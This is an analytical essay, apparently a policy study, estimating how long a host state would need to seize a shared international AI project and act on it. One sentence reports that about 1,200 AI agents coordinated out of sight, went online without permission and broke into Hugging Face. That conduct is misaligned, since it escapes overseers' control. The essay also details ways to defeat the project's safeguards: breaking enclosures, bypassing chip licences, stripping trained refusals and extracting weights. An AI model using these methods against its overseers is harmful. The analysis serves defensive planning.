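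None of the levels specifies how many days the controls would hold. NIST, the American standards institute, calls the levels "increasing, qualitative", so level 4 is better than level 3 by an unstated amount. European certifiers do count time. They use ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025) to score an attack on its duration, the expertise and equipment it takes, and how much knowledge of the device and access to it the attacker needs. A smart card resists attackers of "high" potential if the easiest attack scores 31 points or more, according to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips.

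The points are added into one total, so a score can't be converted back into a time. Two cards with 31 points could resist attack for very different lengths of time, since one may score highly because the attack is slow and the other because it needs rare equipment. The score also overstates the protection against a holder. A state that has hosted the project for years already has access to the device and knows much about it, so the points for those two obstacles reflect little protection.

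FIPS 140-3 may be too low a standard for protecting AI weights. Gekker and colleagues note that it was not written with state attackers explicitly in mind, and report estimates from leading firms that hardware able to resist such attackers will take 18 months to four years to develop. Those estimates don't indicate how long the protection would last once the partners had it.

Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. AI chips are also harder to enclose than key modules. One chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through without letting tools in. If the holder helped design or build the enclosure, it could have left a weakness that only it knows about.

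How far the 2025 attacks apply to such hardware is therefore a matter of judgement. They are not evidence that a level 4 enclosure would fail within an hour. But before Chuang and colleagues built their equipment, other researchers had estimated that it would cost at least 170 times as much as it did. Nobody outside government has seriously tested the best enclosures against a state's resources, so the lack of a publicly known break is weak evidence of how long they would hold. Any government that knows more has reasons to keep quiet, as the United States does about the coded locks on its nuclear weapons.

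The delay also depends on how the hardware responds when it detects an attack. A seal that only shows signs of tampering can expose covert work before a seizure, but it does nothing against a holder that has seized the system openly. In that case, the enclosure has to wipe the keys or destroy the chip. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at a security conference, reported eight tests of small explosive charges for destroying AI chips. The proposed charge costs about $9. The best arrangement pulverised the chip, but in three tests the chip survived or the effect was unclear, which is a poor result for a safeguard that must work the first time.

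### One device or thousands

Destroying chips does less to protect weights than it seems to, because the holder can afford to fail often. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker after secret data may need to defeat only one device. Suppose an attempt succeeds only once in a hundred and otherwise ruins the chip. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

which is 63 per cent after 100 chips and 95 per cent after 300. A large data centre has many thousands. A big model is spread across several chips, so the holder may need a success for each part, but if it extracts a key that unlocks the whole file, one is enough.

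Expiring operating licences force the holder to do far more work. Each chip stops unless it regularly receives a new authorisation, which in a shared system a quorum of partners would have to sign. Once the licences run out, the holder cannot run the weights on the project's chips, even if it can read them. It has to defeat the lock on every chip it wants to use, which Petrie and Aarne say could mean thousands or millions of modifications.

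The delay has two parts, the time to find a method and the time to repeat it. Suppose finding a method takes 60 days, modifying one chip takes eight hours, and the holder has 100 workbenches running day and night. For 10,000 chips the second part takes

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 8}{100 \times 24} \approx 33 \text{ days}$$

and the last chip is ready on day 93. If half the chips broke during the work, the holder would have to process 20,000 of them, which would take 67 days. With 1,000 workbenches, the original 33 days would shrink to about three. These are assumed numbers, since nobody has published a time per chip for such a lock. Petrie and Aarne expect a state that openly broke a treaty might put thousands of technical experts to work on it, so the partners should not rely on a shortage of workbenches.

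The length of the licence matters too. If each one lasted 30 days and the partners had renewed them the day before the seizure, the holder could use every chip for most of the first month while its engineers looked for a way to bypass the licences. Shorter licences would shorten that period, but any quarrel or network failure among the partners would then stop the system sooner.

Licences lose most of their value if the holder finds a way to defeat them all at once. A flaw in the chips' built-in software might let the holder unlock every chip remotely, and a stolen signing key would let it issue its own licences. Petrie and Aarne describe a design in which a tampered chip loses the built-in software it needs to run, and note that one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak that software and so revive every tampered chip. In all these cases the 33 days no longer apply, and the controls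 hold only until the holder finds the flaw or obtains the secret.

Licences based on software changes could arrive fairly soon, but they depend on the limited physical security of existing chips. A lock built into new chips would be stronger. Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would replace older ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. A system built before then would have the weaker software licences.

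### Split keys and trained refusals

If the key is split among the partners, the holder has to persuade or coerce them, because faster computers cannot make up for a missing share. In MacAskill's plan, the US would need the shares of five other founding members, and nobody appears to have estimated how long it would take to win them over or coerce them. The earlier example assumed 90 days for coercion, which could be far too long if the holder already guarantees its partners' security, and far too short if rivals hold the shares.

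The bigger weakness of a split key is that a quorum of keyholders has already unlocked the weights of a running system, so a holder that seizes the machines does not need anyone else's share unless the chips wipe their keys during the seizure. The delay a split key adds therefore depends on the hardware, and the key shares hardly matter if the holder can break into the enclosure in an hour.

Adding sites can make this worse. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* observes that running the same work in more places makes the results easier to check but the secrets harder to keep, because a single compromised site can leak them. MacAskill, for example, would put half of the compute outside the US, which would give other founders a chance to extract the weights. Splitting the computation so that no site has the whole secret avoids the problem, but it is considerably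 slower and adds considerable network traffic.

There may also be a copy of the secret that the partners don't control. The Ritual employee thinks that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys of the processors they sell, though this is speculation. If they do, an American holder might get past the protection with a legal order to a company on its own territory, without any laboratory work. Gekker and colleagues point out that today's systems leave key management to the chip vendor by default, and suggest that a purpose-built weight module may need a different arrangement. For a shared system, the obvious choice would be an arrangement in which no single government can compel the vendor.

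The partners could also train the model to refuse any task without proof that a quorum has approved it. This would stop a holder that could only send requests to the captured system, but would do little against one that could read its weights. Gekker and colleagues cite research in which relatively few training examples removed a model's safeguards and left its abilities intact, so the five days allowed for retraining in the earlier example may be more than the holder needs. Trained refusals would mainly keep the holder from using the machines on the first day.

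### The ceiling set by rebuilding

A holder that cannot break any of the controls can still train a replacement. It needs chips, data and people who know how the project trained the original, and as host it may have all three. Those people save it a great deal of time because they remember which experiments failed.

Two well-documented training runs give a rough idea of how long this takes. Petrie and Aarne report that Meta's run for Llama 3, a model with 405 billion weights, lasted at least 54 days on 16,000 chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days on 2,048 chips. If halving the chips doubled the training time, the Llama run would take at least 108 days and the DeepSeek run 112. Both models date from 2024, and the figures leave out data preparation and much of the later training that makes a model useful. But a holder with half the project's compute could plausibly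 finish in well under the 300 days assumed in the earlier example.

Controls on the chips can raise this ceiling, because the holder also needs chips to rebuild. If the licences on the project's chips expired, the holder could not train a replacement on them until it defeated the lock. Licences and kill switches are therefore useful even when the weights are perfectly safe. But they have no effect on chips outside the project, and the US has a great many of those.

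If the holder had chips the partners were not watching, it could also begin training before the seizure. The partners would then have only the time left under the ceiling, or none.

### The excludability ratio

The ceiling is lower if the holder does not have to start from nothing. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, provide a way to measure this. They want many strangers to be able to train and run a model together over the internet without any of them obtaining all of it. Their excludability ratio is

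$$E = \frac{\text{compute needed to make an equally good model using what the attacker learned}}{\text{compute used to train the original}}$$

If $E$ is 1, taking part gave the attacker no advantage. If it is close to zero, the attacker practically has the model.

To keep the ratio high, the method splits the model into consecutive stages and gives each participant only one. Every so often, neighbouring stages agree on a random matrix $T$. One multiplies its outgoing weights $V$ by $T$, the other multiplies its incoming weights $U$ by the inverse, and both then forget $T$. The model as a whole works as before, because

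$$(VT)(T^{-1}U) = VU$$

but pieces from different times no longer fit together. Changing the matrices every 30 seconds made a small model respond about 3 per cent more slowly.

Long and colleagues then tested what an attacker could do with a full set of mismatched pieces from a model with about a billion weights. The assembled pieces performed about as badly as an untrained model. Retraining them to a set standard took at least 60 per cent of the compute needed to train a model to that standard from scratch.

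The ratio converts directly into days. If the project trained its model in $T_0$ days on all its chips, and the holder has a fraction $h$ as many, then rebuilding takes about

$$t_{\text{rebuild}} = \frac{E \times T_0}{h}$$

Suppose the original run took 60 days.

| Excludability ratio | Holder has half as many chips | Holder has as many chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 days | 60 days |
| 0.6 | 72 days | 36 days |
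| 0.1 | 12 days | 6 days |

If the holder had half the chips, a leak that lowered the ratio from 1 to 0.6 would shorten the breakout time by 48 days, even if every lock held. A ratio of 0.1 would make most locks pointless, since the holder could rebuild in less than two weeks.

Nobody has measured the ratio for a holder, but there are reasons to expect it to start below 1. A host may have earlier versions of the model or parts of its weights. It has probably also used the finished system for years, and Gekker and colleagues warn that someone can train a copy on a model's answers even if the weights never leave their module. They regard this as an open problem for many uses of AI.

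The figure of 0.6 is also weak evidence for a shared system. It comes from simulations on a single machine, with a model about 400 times smaller than Llama 3. More importantly, Long and colleagues assume that an attacker controls only a small share of the computers and has to collect the stages one at a time. They acknowledge that the protection weakens if a large share of the participants are dishonest. A holder with half the chips might have every stage at once, all matching, and the ratio would then be practically zero.

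The partners could avoid that by never placing a full set of stages in one country. Every answer would then have to cross a border, which would slow the system down and let any country that hosted an essential stage stop it. After a seizure, the holder would have perhaps half a model, with pieces that fit together. The experiment started from a full set of pieces that did not fit, so it is still unknown how much work it would take to rebuild a missing half.

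## How long from control to decisive action

A holder can have readable weights and working chips and still be a long time away from an outcome that the partners cannot reverse. How long depends on the endpoint used. For uranium the endpoint is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI. A limit on training operations, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, would not work as an endpoint because better training methods keep changing what a given number of operations can produce.

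Writers on AI have in effect used three endpoints for breakout time: when the holder can run the system freely, when it has a lead the partners cannot close, or when it can coerce or disarm them. The earlier example allowed 180 days for decisive action without specifying which endpoint applied.

### Running the system freely

Under Barnett and Scher's definition, breakout time would end as soon as the holder could run the system without the quorum's approval, since a shared project would prohibit that. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that whoever has final authority over the first AGI would by default also control the systems that follow it, which is a reason to take this early endpoint seriously. They add that other countries might preserve the balance of power by threatening the leading state until it gave them the weights, which suggests that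 access alone is very valuable.

A holder with readable weights and repaired machines has already reached this point, so there is no further time to estimate. The partners still need to know how much the holder has gained, which they can roughly estimate from the number of copies it can run.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, made this kind of estimate for a single company. They reckon that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day, a token being the fragment of text that a model produces at each step. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues take as one researcher's working day. Suppose a shared project has as much capacity as OpenAI and the holder seizes half of it. The copies could then do

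$$\frac{0.5 \times 10^{13}}{5 \times 10^{5}} = 10^{7}$$

researcher-days of work every day, the output of ten million people. If each copy wrote 50 tokens a second around the clock, it would produce 4.3 million tokens a day, so about 1.2 million copies could run at once, each doing the work of nearly nine people.

Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which puts the holder's workforce between one million and 100 million. They also assume that a model as good as an expert researcher costs no more to run than today's models. If it cost ten times as much, their estimate of ten million workers would fall to one million. The estimate also assumes that no chips are used for training or experiments. It doesn't measure how much the workers would achieve, and many of them might duplicate each other's work.

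A holder that had unlocked only one chip in a hundred would have the equivalent of 100,000 researchers, while the leading AI companies employ thousands. The holder would therefore have more research labor than any of those companies well before its engineers unlocked the last chip.

The partners could use the same arithmetic to agree on a counterpart to the 25 kilograms. It might be readable weights for a named model, plus enough chips to generate 50 billion tokens a day, which on these assumptions would do the work of 100,000 researchers. They could count the chips, but they would have to keep lowering the agreed number as better software let each chip produce more tokens.

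### A lead the partners cannot close

Ten million automated researchers could work on improving the next model, which would in turn improve the researchers. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson, 2025) distinguishes feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production. A holder could use the software loop first because it is the only one that needs no new factories.

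Chan and colleagues model that loop. If $A$ is the quality of the software and $E$ the amount of research effort, progress follows

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress and $\beta$ how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, effort grows in step with software quality. Progress then speeds up if $r = \lambda/\beta$ is greater than one and fades if it is less.

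Earlier research on three fields of AI gave central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average these to get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, which means that each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace, software is improving ten times as fast after about 17 months. The table uses the same figures to show how far the holder would pull ahead of partners who continued at today's pace.

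| Time after AI takes over all research | Holder's software, compared with the start | Partners' software | Holder's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.7 times better | 2.5 times better | 1.05 times |
| 12 months | 13 times better | 6.3 times better | 2 times |
| 17 months | 320 times better | 14 times better | 23 times |

After six months the holder is hardly ahead, so on these figures the 180 days of the earlier example would be far too short. But the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any immediate jump from adding millions of workers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whose work Sytsma (2026) uses in the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, think that automating AI research could speed up software progress three to six times. Software that now doubles in quality every six months would then double every one or two. In 180 days the holder's software would become eight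 to 64 times better, while the partners' would become twice as good. How quickly the speed-up arrives therefore matters as much as its eventual size.

The estimates of $r$ are also uncertain. For two of the three fields, the plausible range extends below one, where progress fades. The data come from years when companies were adding chips rapidly, so some of the gains that researchers credit to better software may have needed the extra chips. A holder that had lost its foreign suppliers would have only roughly the chips it seized, so its $r$ would probably be lower.

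In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) considers this situation, in which the numbers of chips and human researchers are fixed. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it gets out of each chip on those tasks. More copies of a mediocre model can't replace a better one, just as a huge number of first-year students would not match one outstanding researcher. But a better model that spreads the same chips over more tasks has too little labor for each. Progress is self-reinforcing only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough, and the slower of the two limits the pace.

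Tadepalli measures capability and efficiency each by its return, the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Acceleration sustains itself only if both returns exceed one. His central estimate is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of his simulations. It never occurred in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains, but it occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Partners who wanted to know whether a holder could keep accelerating ahead of them would learn most by measuring efficiency, and in a shared project they might be able to do that themselves before any seizure. They would not be safe even if the efficiency return were below one, since the holder could still get a temporary burst of faster progress.

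A technical lead can shrink again if others copy it. Sytsma asks when a lead becomes permanent in economic terms, using a model of two competing blocs. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use generates data that improves the AI, and the income pays for more hardware. Rivals catch up by copying, and demand gradually saturates. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows by itself if

$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

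where $\beta$ (a different quantity from the one above) is how strongly use improves the technology and $\rho$ how strongly better technology increases use. On the other side, $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ are the rates at which the leads in technology and in use would otherwise shrink. In one of Sytsma's examples the left side is 0.81 and the right side 0.04, so the lead grows. In another, where AI progress has hit a wall, they are 0.005 and 0.06 and the rivals catch up.

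Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. The two blocs converged in about 20 per cent of them, and in about half the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. At that gap, a leader that invested a tenth of its income in hardware would spend as much in one year as the follower earned in ten. Almost all the simulations that reached the 100-fold gap involved AI that improved itself, and they took about ten years on average to get there. Giving the leader a head start of 24 months instead of three made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the blocs converged.

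These shares reflect the ranges Sytsma chose, many of which he calls speculative, so they are not probabilities. The ten-year figure also overstates how long the partners have, because a lead can become impossible to close long before it reaches 100-fold. The partners could see the gap reach five-fold without knowing which kind of simulated outcome they were heading for.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a peaceful route to the same position. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, a country with more than half of the world's output could eventually leave everyone else behind. The US has about a quarter. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the US to about 70 per cent. Forethought doubts this would happen by default, because other countries would copy the new technology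 unless the leader made a large, coordinated effort to stop them. But spying and reverse engineering move at a human pace, so they might not keep up if the leader's progress were many times faster than today's.

Trade is a more immediate problem for a holder that has just seized a shared system. No country can make advanced chips alone, and in MacAskill's plan the victims of a seizure would include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the process. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. It thinks a country already on course to dominate might briefly accept that loss, but a holder would be gambling on growth that had not yet begun.

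### Factories, energy and experiments

Software cannot improve indefinitely on the same machines. Chan and colleagues note that a leading training run can take three months or more, but they calculate that the last doubling before progress becomes ten times faster takes about two weeks. So the holder would have to improve existing models without retraining them from scratch, or make training much faster, and nobody yet knows how far either approach can go.

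Experiments and automated researchers both need chips, so every chip used to test an idea is one fewer for running the researchers. If ideas have to be tested at nearly the size of the largest models, experiments will need more computing power as models grow, and the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. If small tests are good enough, this limit is much weaker. The limit, if it exists, would affect a holder that seized half of a project's chips sooner than a company that could buy more.

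New hardware takes years to build. Sytsma uses construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. A data centre that draws a gigawatt also needs about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. A government could speed up construction by waiving permits and taking electricity from other users, but it would still need equipment from abroad. Hardware also limits how far wider use alone can extend a lead. Only two of Sytsma's 4,000 simulations reached the 100-fold gap through use and data without either self-improving AI or heavy reinvestment in hardware.

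The limits are tightest where the holder has to test something in the physical world. An AI system can check a program within seconds, but a new drug or weapon needs trials. These limits favour attackers in some fields. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

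### Coercing or disarming the partners

The most demanding endpoint is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning one large enough for complete world domination. MacAskill and Hadshar think the first project to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might reach it. They say such a project might quickly raise an army or "bloodlessly" disarm every other military power, but they call this speculative and give no date. A decisive advantage would be more likely if AI improved faster and for longer, and if the project relied less on outsiders. A holder that seized the shared system would turn the partners it relied on into outsiders.

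James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that AI could reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear state. The attacker would have to find and destroy every weapon on the first attempt, with no realistic test beforehand. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks or deliver a bomb some other way. Even a state with an enormous economic and military lead would not dare to invade.

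An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, reaches a similar conclusion about submarines and mobile missiles. Better AI would help find them but also help hide them, for instance with underwater drones that imitate a submarine. Any decisive lead might be brief and hard to recognise.

A scenario in a paper published by OpenAI allows a rough estimate. In it, AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster from 2030, so that by 2040 navies have capabilities nobody had expected until much later. At that rate, 180 days would yield about five years of ordinary progress. That might expose some submarines, but it seems unlikely to expose all of them, and the holder would need to be sure of finding every one.

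Most partners, however, have no nuclear weapons. Of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan, only the US and the UK do, and several others depend on American protection. An American holder could coerce some of them with its existing forces, before the seized system has invented anything. The obstacle is the political damage to the holder, which AI might reduce by making threats easier to hide or deny. So for these partners, the supposedly most distant finish line may come before the holder has a lead that others cannot close.

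No one can be sure of noticing when the holder crosses this line, either. In 1949 American and British aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test, and some officials in Washington still doubted it. The Modern War Institute essay predicts that there will be no such signal when someone first deploys a superintelligence. Another contributor to the collection, Karl Mueller, argues that leaders act on what they believe a rival can do. Partners who feared that a holder was about to disarm them might attack it even if Fearon were right.

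### If organisations set the pace

All these estimates treat AI's abilities as the main limit on AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they argue that people and organisations will change more slowly, and that this will limit how fast AI affects society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

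They also see a growing gap between open-ended tasks and tasks where success is easy to check, at which AI has improved rapidly. When their project had leading AI agents produce research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. But Chan and colleagues cite an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop, where standards are somewhat laxer than at main conferences. If AI learns open-ended research last, the 17 months in the earlier calculation would begin late, because they start only when AI can do all the research.

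A slow economy would delay the 100-fold income gap most. Factories, hospitals and ministries would have to learn to use the seized system, and the leader would grow rich only as fast as they learned. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, estimates that in safety-critical fields AI use lags decades behind invention. Disarming a major power would also be slow, because armed forces have to buy equipment, train people and practise together.

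Running the system freely would remain fast, because no hospital or ministry would have to change anything. Cyberattacks would probably stay fast too, because an AI can check immediately whether it has broken in. In 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work separately on security tests coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. This fell far short of disabling a country's defences, but it required no reorganisation.

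The argument also applies less well to a government that seizes the system than to an ordinary economy. Regulation causes part of the delay in clinical trials and similar cases, and a government willing to break an international agreement can also suspend its own rules. It has no similar way to make engineers gain experience faster or its officers trust a new weapon sooner. Kapoor and colleagues therefore give the partners some reassurance about a holder's long-term dominance but almost none about the first weeks.

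### From weeks to years

In the earlier example, the holder took 81 days to reach full use of the seized system, or 16 if every stage went fast. The table adds the time needed to reach each endpoint.

| The clock stops when the holder | Time after full use | Total from the start of the seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Can run the system freely | None | 81 days (16 if fast) |
| Can coerce or disarm the partners | 180 days, assumed; no published figure | 261 days |
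| Is improving software ten times as fast as today | About 17 months, after Chan and colleagues | About 20 months |
| Has 100 times the partners' income | About 10 years, after Sytsma | Just over 10 years |

The same seizure therefore takes two weeks or ten years, depending on which endpoint is used. The order of the endpoints could also change. Coercing the Netherlands might take an American holder less time than the table lists, and disarming a nuclear power might never succeed.

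The line that matters to a partner depends on how it plans to respond. A kill switch in the data centre stops working once the holder can run the weights on other chips, so partners who rely on it must use the first line. Partners who plan to withhold chipmaking equipment have longer, because this affects the holder only when it needs new chips. A partner with its own nuclear weapons may keep some influence until the holder can disarm it. The UK and the Netherlands could therefore reasonably use different breakout times for the same machines in the same project.

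## Whether the captive system could shorten the time

The 261 days in the running example are based on people doing all the work at ordinary speed. But the system the holder would be seizing could do part of that work much faster, and the holder probably has other AI models too. The partners therefore need to estimate how much time AI could take off each stage.

A locked system cannot help unlock itself, because chips cannot run a model whose weights they cannot decrypt. Help in getting past the controls has to come from uses of the shared system that the partners already permit, or from the holder's other models. The captive system can help freely only with the later stages, once the holder has readable weights.

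### Help before the unlock

The holder is also a member of the project, so it would routinely use the shared system before any seizure, and some of that permitted work would be useful for a seizure. For example, the holder could legitimately have the system check the project's security, then use the resulting list of weaknesses to seize the system. MacAskill's plan for Forethought doesn't make clear whether starting a new security research programme would be an ordinary decision, which the US could make alone, or a major one. The partners could limit the risk by insisting that every member receives the results at the same time.

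A seizure might also happen while the system is running, with its weights decrypted inside the protected chips. Unless the partners shut the system down or the chips wiped their keys, the holder could keep sending it requests until the operating licences ran out, without seeing the weights. The help the holder got would depend on whether the model refused.

The holder's other models would probably be weaker. If the holder had stopped training its own frontier models, as MacAskill's plan requires, it would have only older models and public ones, and they would fall further behind each year.

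### What a speed-up does to the total

Suppose AI can do a share $f$ of the work in a stage, and does it $s$ times as fast as people. A stage that takes people $t$ days then takes

$$t\left(1 - f + \frac{f}{s}\right)$$

If AI can do half of a 60-day task ten times as fast, the human half still takes 30 days and the AI half takes three, for a total of 33. This calculation is an application of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much faster a whole program runs when only part of it is sped up.

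The table applies it to the running example with assumed shares.

| Stage | People only | Share AI can do ($f$) | With AI ten times as fast | With infinitely fast AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the sites | 1 day | 0 | 1 day | 1 day |
| Getting past the controls | 60 days | 0.5 | 33 days | 30 days |
| Restoring the system | 20 days | 0.9 | 3.8 days | 2 days |
| Decisive action | 180 days | 0.5 | 99 days | 90 days |
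| Total | 261 days | | 137 days | 123 days |

If AI helps only after the unlock, the controls still take 60 days and the total is 164 days. Help from other models with the controls therefore saves the holder only 27 days, while help with decisive action saves 81. The speed of those other models also matters little. If they were three times as fast as people instead of ten times, the controls would take 40 days instead of 33.

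The share of the work AI can do matters more than its speed. Doubling the speed from ten to 20 cuts the total by only seven days, to 130, while raising the share of decisive action that AI can do from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts it by 16 days. The 123 days are a minimum only while these shares stay the same, and better AI would probably raise them.

The value of 0.9 for restoration suits a stage that is mostly software work. In the earlier version of the example, repairing machines and power supplies took 15 of the 20 days, so AI could speed up at most a quarter of the stage, which would take 15.5 days instead of 3.8. When the stages overlapped, the seizure took 186 days. The same assumptions about AI would reduce that to about 101 days if AI also sped up the preparation for decisive action. If it didn't, the holder would get past the controls before it was ready to act, and the seizure would take 126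 days.

The formula works only if the original estimates leave AI out. An expert who says that decisive action would take 180 days may already be assuming help from thousands of copies of the seized system, and applying the speed-up again would count that help twice.

### What AI has done for code-breaking

In September 2026 AI agents helped raise the public record for factoring RSA numbers from 829 bits to 896. RSA is a widely used method for encryption and digital signatures, and its security depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Anyone who can factor a key can read messages encrypted with it and forge its owner's signatures.

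Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, reached 862 bits on 3 September. AI's contribution was unclear at first. Hall reported in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Lu had seemingly used none, although the account of Cognition's own AI agent suggested otherwise. On the Czech site Root.cz, kjfriedo credited graphics chips (GPUs) and AI agents in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*.

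The second record is easier to interpret. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) published the two factors of an 896-bit number, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude on 19 September. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that he used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs. The factoring took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to some 1,100 GPUs running continuously for that period. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) notes that the result came from coordinating computing capacity, not from a new algorithm.

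AI sped up the software work, but the arithmetic still needed many chips. Nobody ran the same project without AI, so $s$ can't be estimated from this case. Some of the jump may be due to how few people had tried. The previous record, set in 2020, took the equivalent of 2,700 years on a single processor core, spread over tens of thousands of machines, according to SciTechDaily. One of the researchers behind it told Hall that the 862-bit number should take about three times as much computing and was "certainly feasible".

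Partners can defend against this kind of progress with longer keys. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, made attacks on 1,024-bit RSA keys cheaper, but keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure (Kovacs 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic 2026) also puts 2,048-bit keys out of reach of conventional computers. No AI, however capable, can work out a split key from too few shares.

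### Software flaws and physical work

A holder would probably look for a way around the encryption. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) used AI agents with a single iterative workflow to find vulnerabilities in Windows drivers, the Linux kernel, web applications and firmware (the software built into devices). Firmware matters most here because the operating licences depend on it. They studied software in general, so their work gives no figure for how much sooner agents would find a flaw in hardened AI chips.

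Nobody appears to have measured how much AI speeds up physical attacks on tamper-resistant hardware. Evidence from science suggests that AI helps less with work done by hand than with other work. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would make them about 1.2 times as fast. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the same study found that AI helped less in the laboratory.

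This favours controls that require physical work on every chip. In the earlier example of expiring licences, the holder needed 60 days to find a method and another 33 to modify the chips. AI that could do half of the search ten times as fast would cut the search to 33 days, but the modifications would still take 33, so the last chip would be ready on day 66 instead of day 93. If an agent found a firmware flaw that unlocked all the chips at once, the holder would not need to modify them physically. A lock that requires physical work on every chip is therefore much more useful if its firmware is small enough for the partners to check thoroughly.

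### What AI has done for programmers and AI researchers

The best evidence about $f$ comes from programming. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer ordered them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program.

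Developers produced about 12 per cent more when they started using AI. The gain grew with experience, but output doubled only in the tenth month. The gain was largest in recently started projects and barely present in old ones. He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound for the industry because the company was an unusually favourable case, with no limits on AI use.

A holder that began using AI on the day of the seizure would probably get a gain closer to the 12 per cent than to the doubling, since the seizure might be over in less than ten months. But a host that had used the shared system for years would already have the experience, which is another way to prepare without breaking any rule.

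An increase in code does not bring an equal increase in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined public records of more than 100,000 developers with data on their use of AI tools. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and recorded 180 per cent more code changes. They worked on only 50 per cent more projects and issued only 30 per cent more releases, the packaged versions that users can install. People still had to review the changes and decide what to ship, which limited the increase in releases.

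If AI sped up only code-writing, making it 17 times as fast, and releases rose by 30 per cent, then writing code was about a quarter of the job. Demirer and colleagues use a somewhat different model that leads to the same kind of limit. Even unlimited automation of the early steps gives a finite gain if people are still needed for the later ones.

AI research is closer to what a holder would do with a seized system. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly gave participants one of two Claude models and asked them to speed up a script for retraining a model. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is a 1.8-fold speed-up between models released less than a year apart, on a task much like the software part of restoration. The pilot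 does not show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

Another METR team spent 11 weeks examining AI research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports the team's estimate that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that, tentatively, AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. AI alone would therefore give a speed-up of roughly 1.8. If AI does its share of the work ten times as fast as people, that share must be about 0.5, the value the example assumes for decisive action.

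The match is partly luck. The team's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence the researchers considered most informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise found that coding agents speed up the company's research unevenly.

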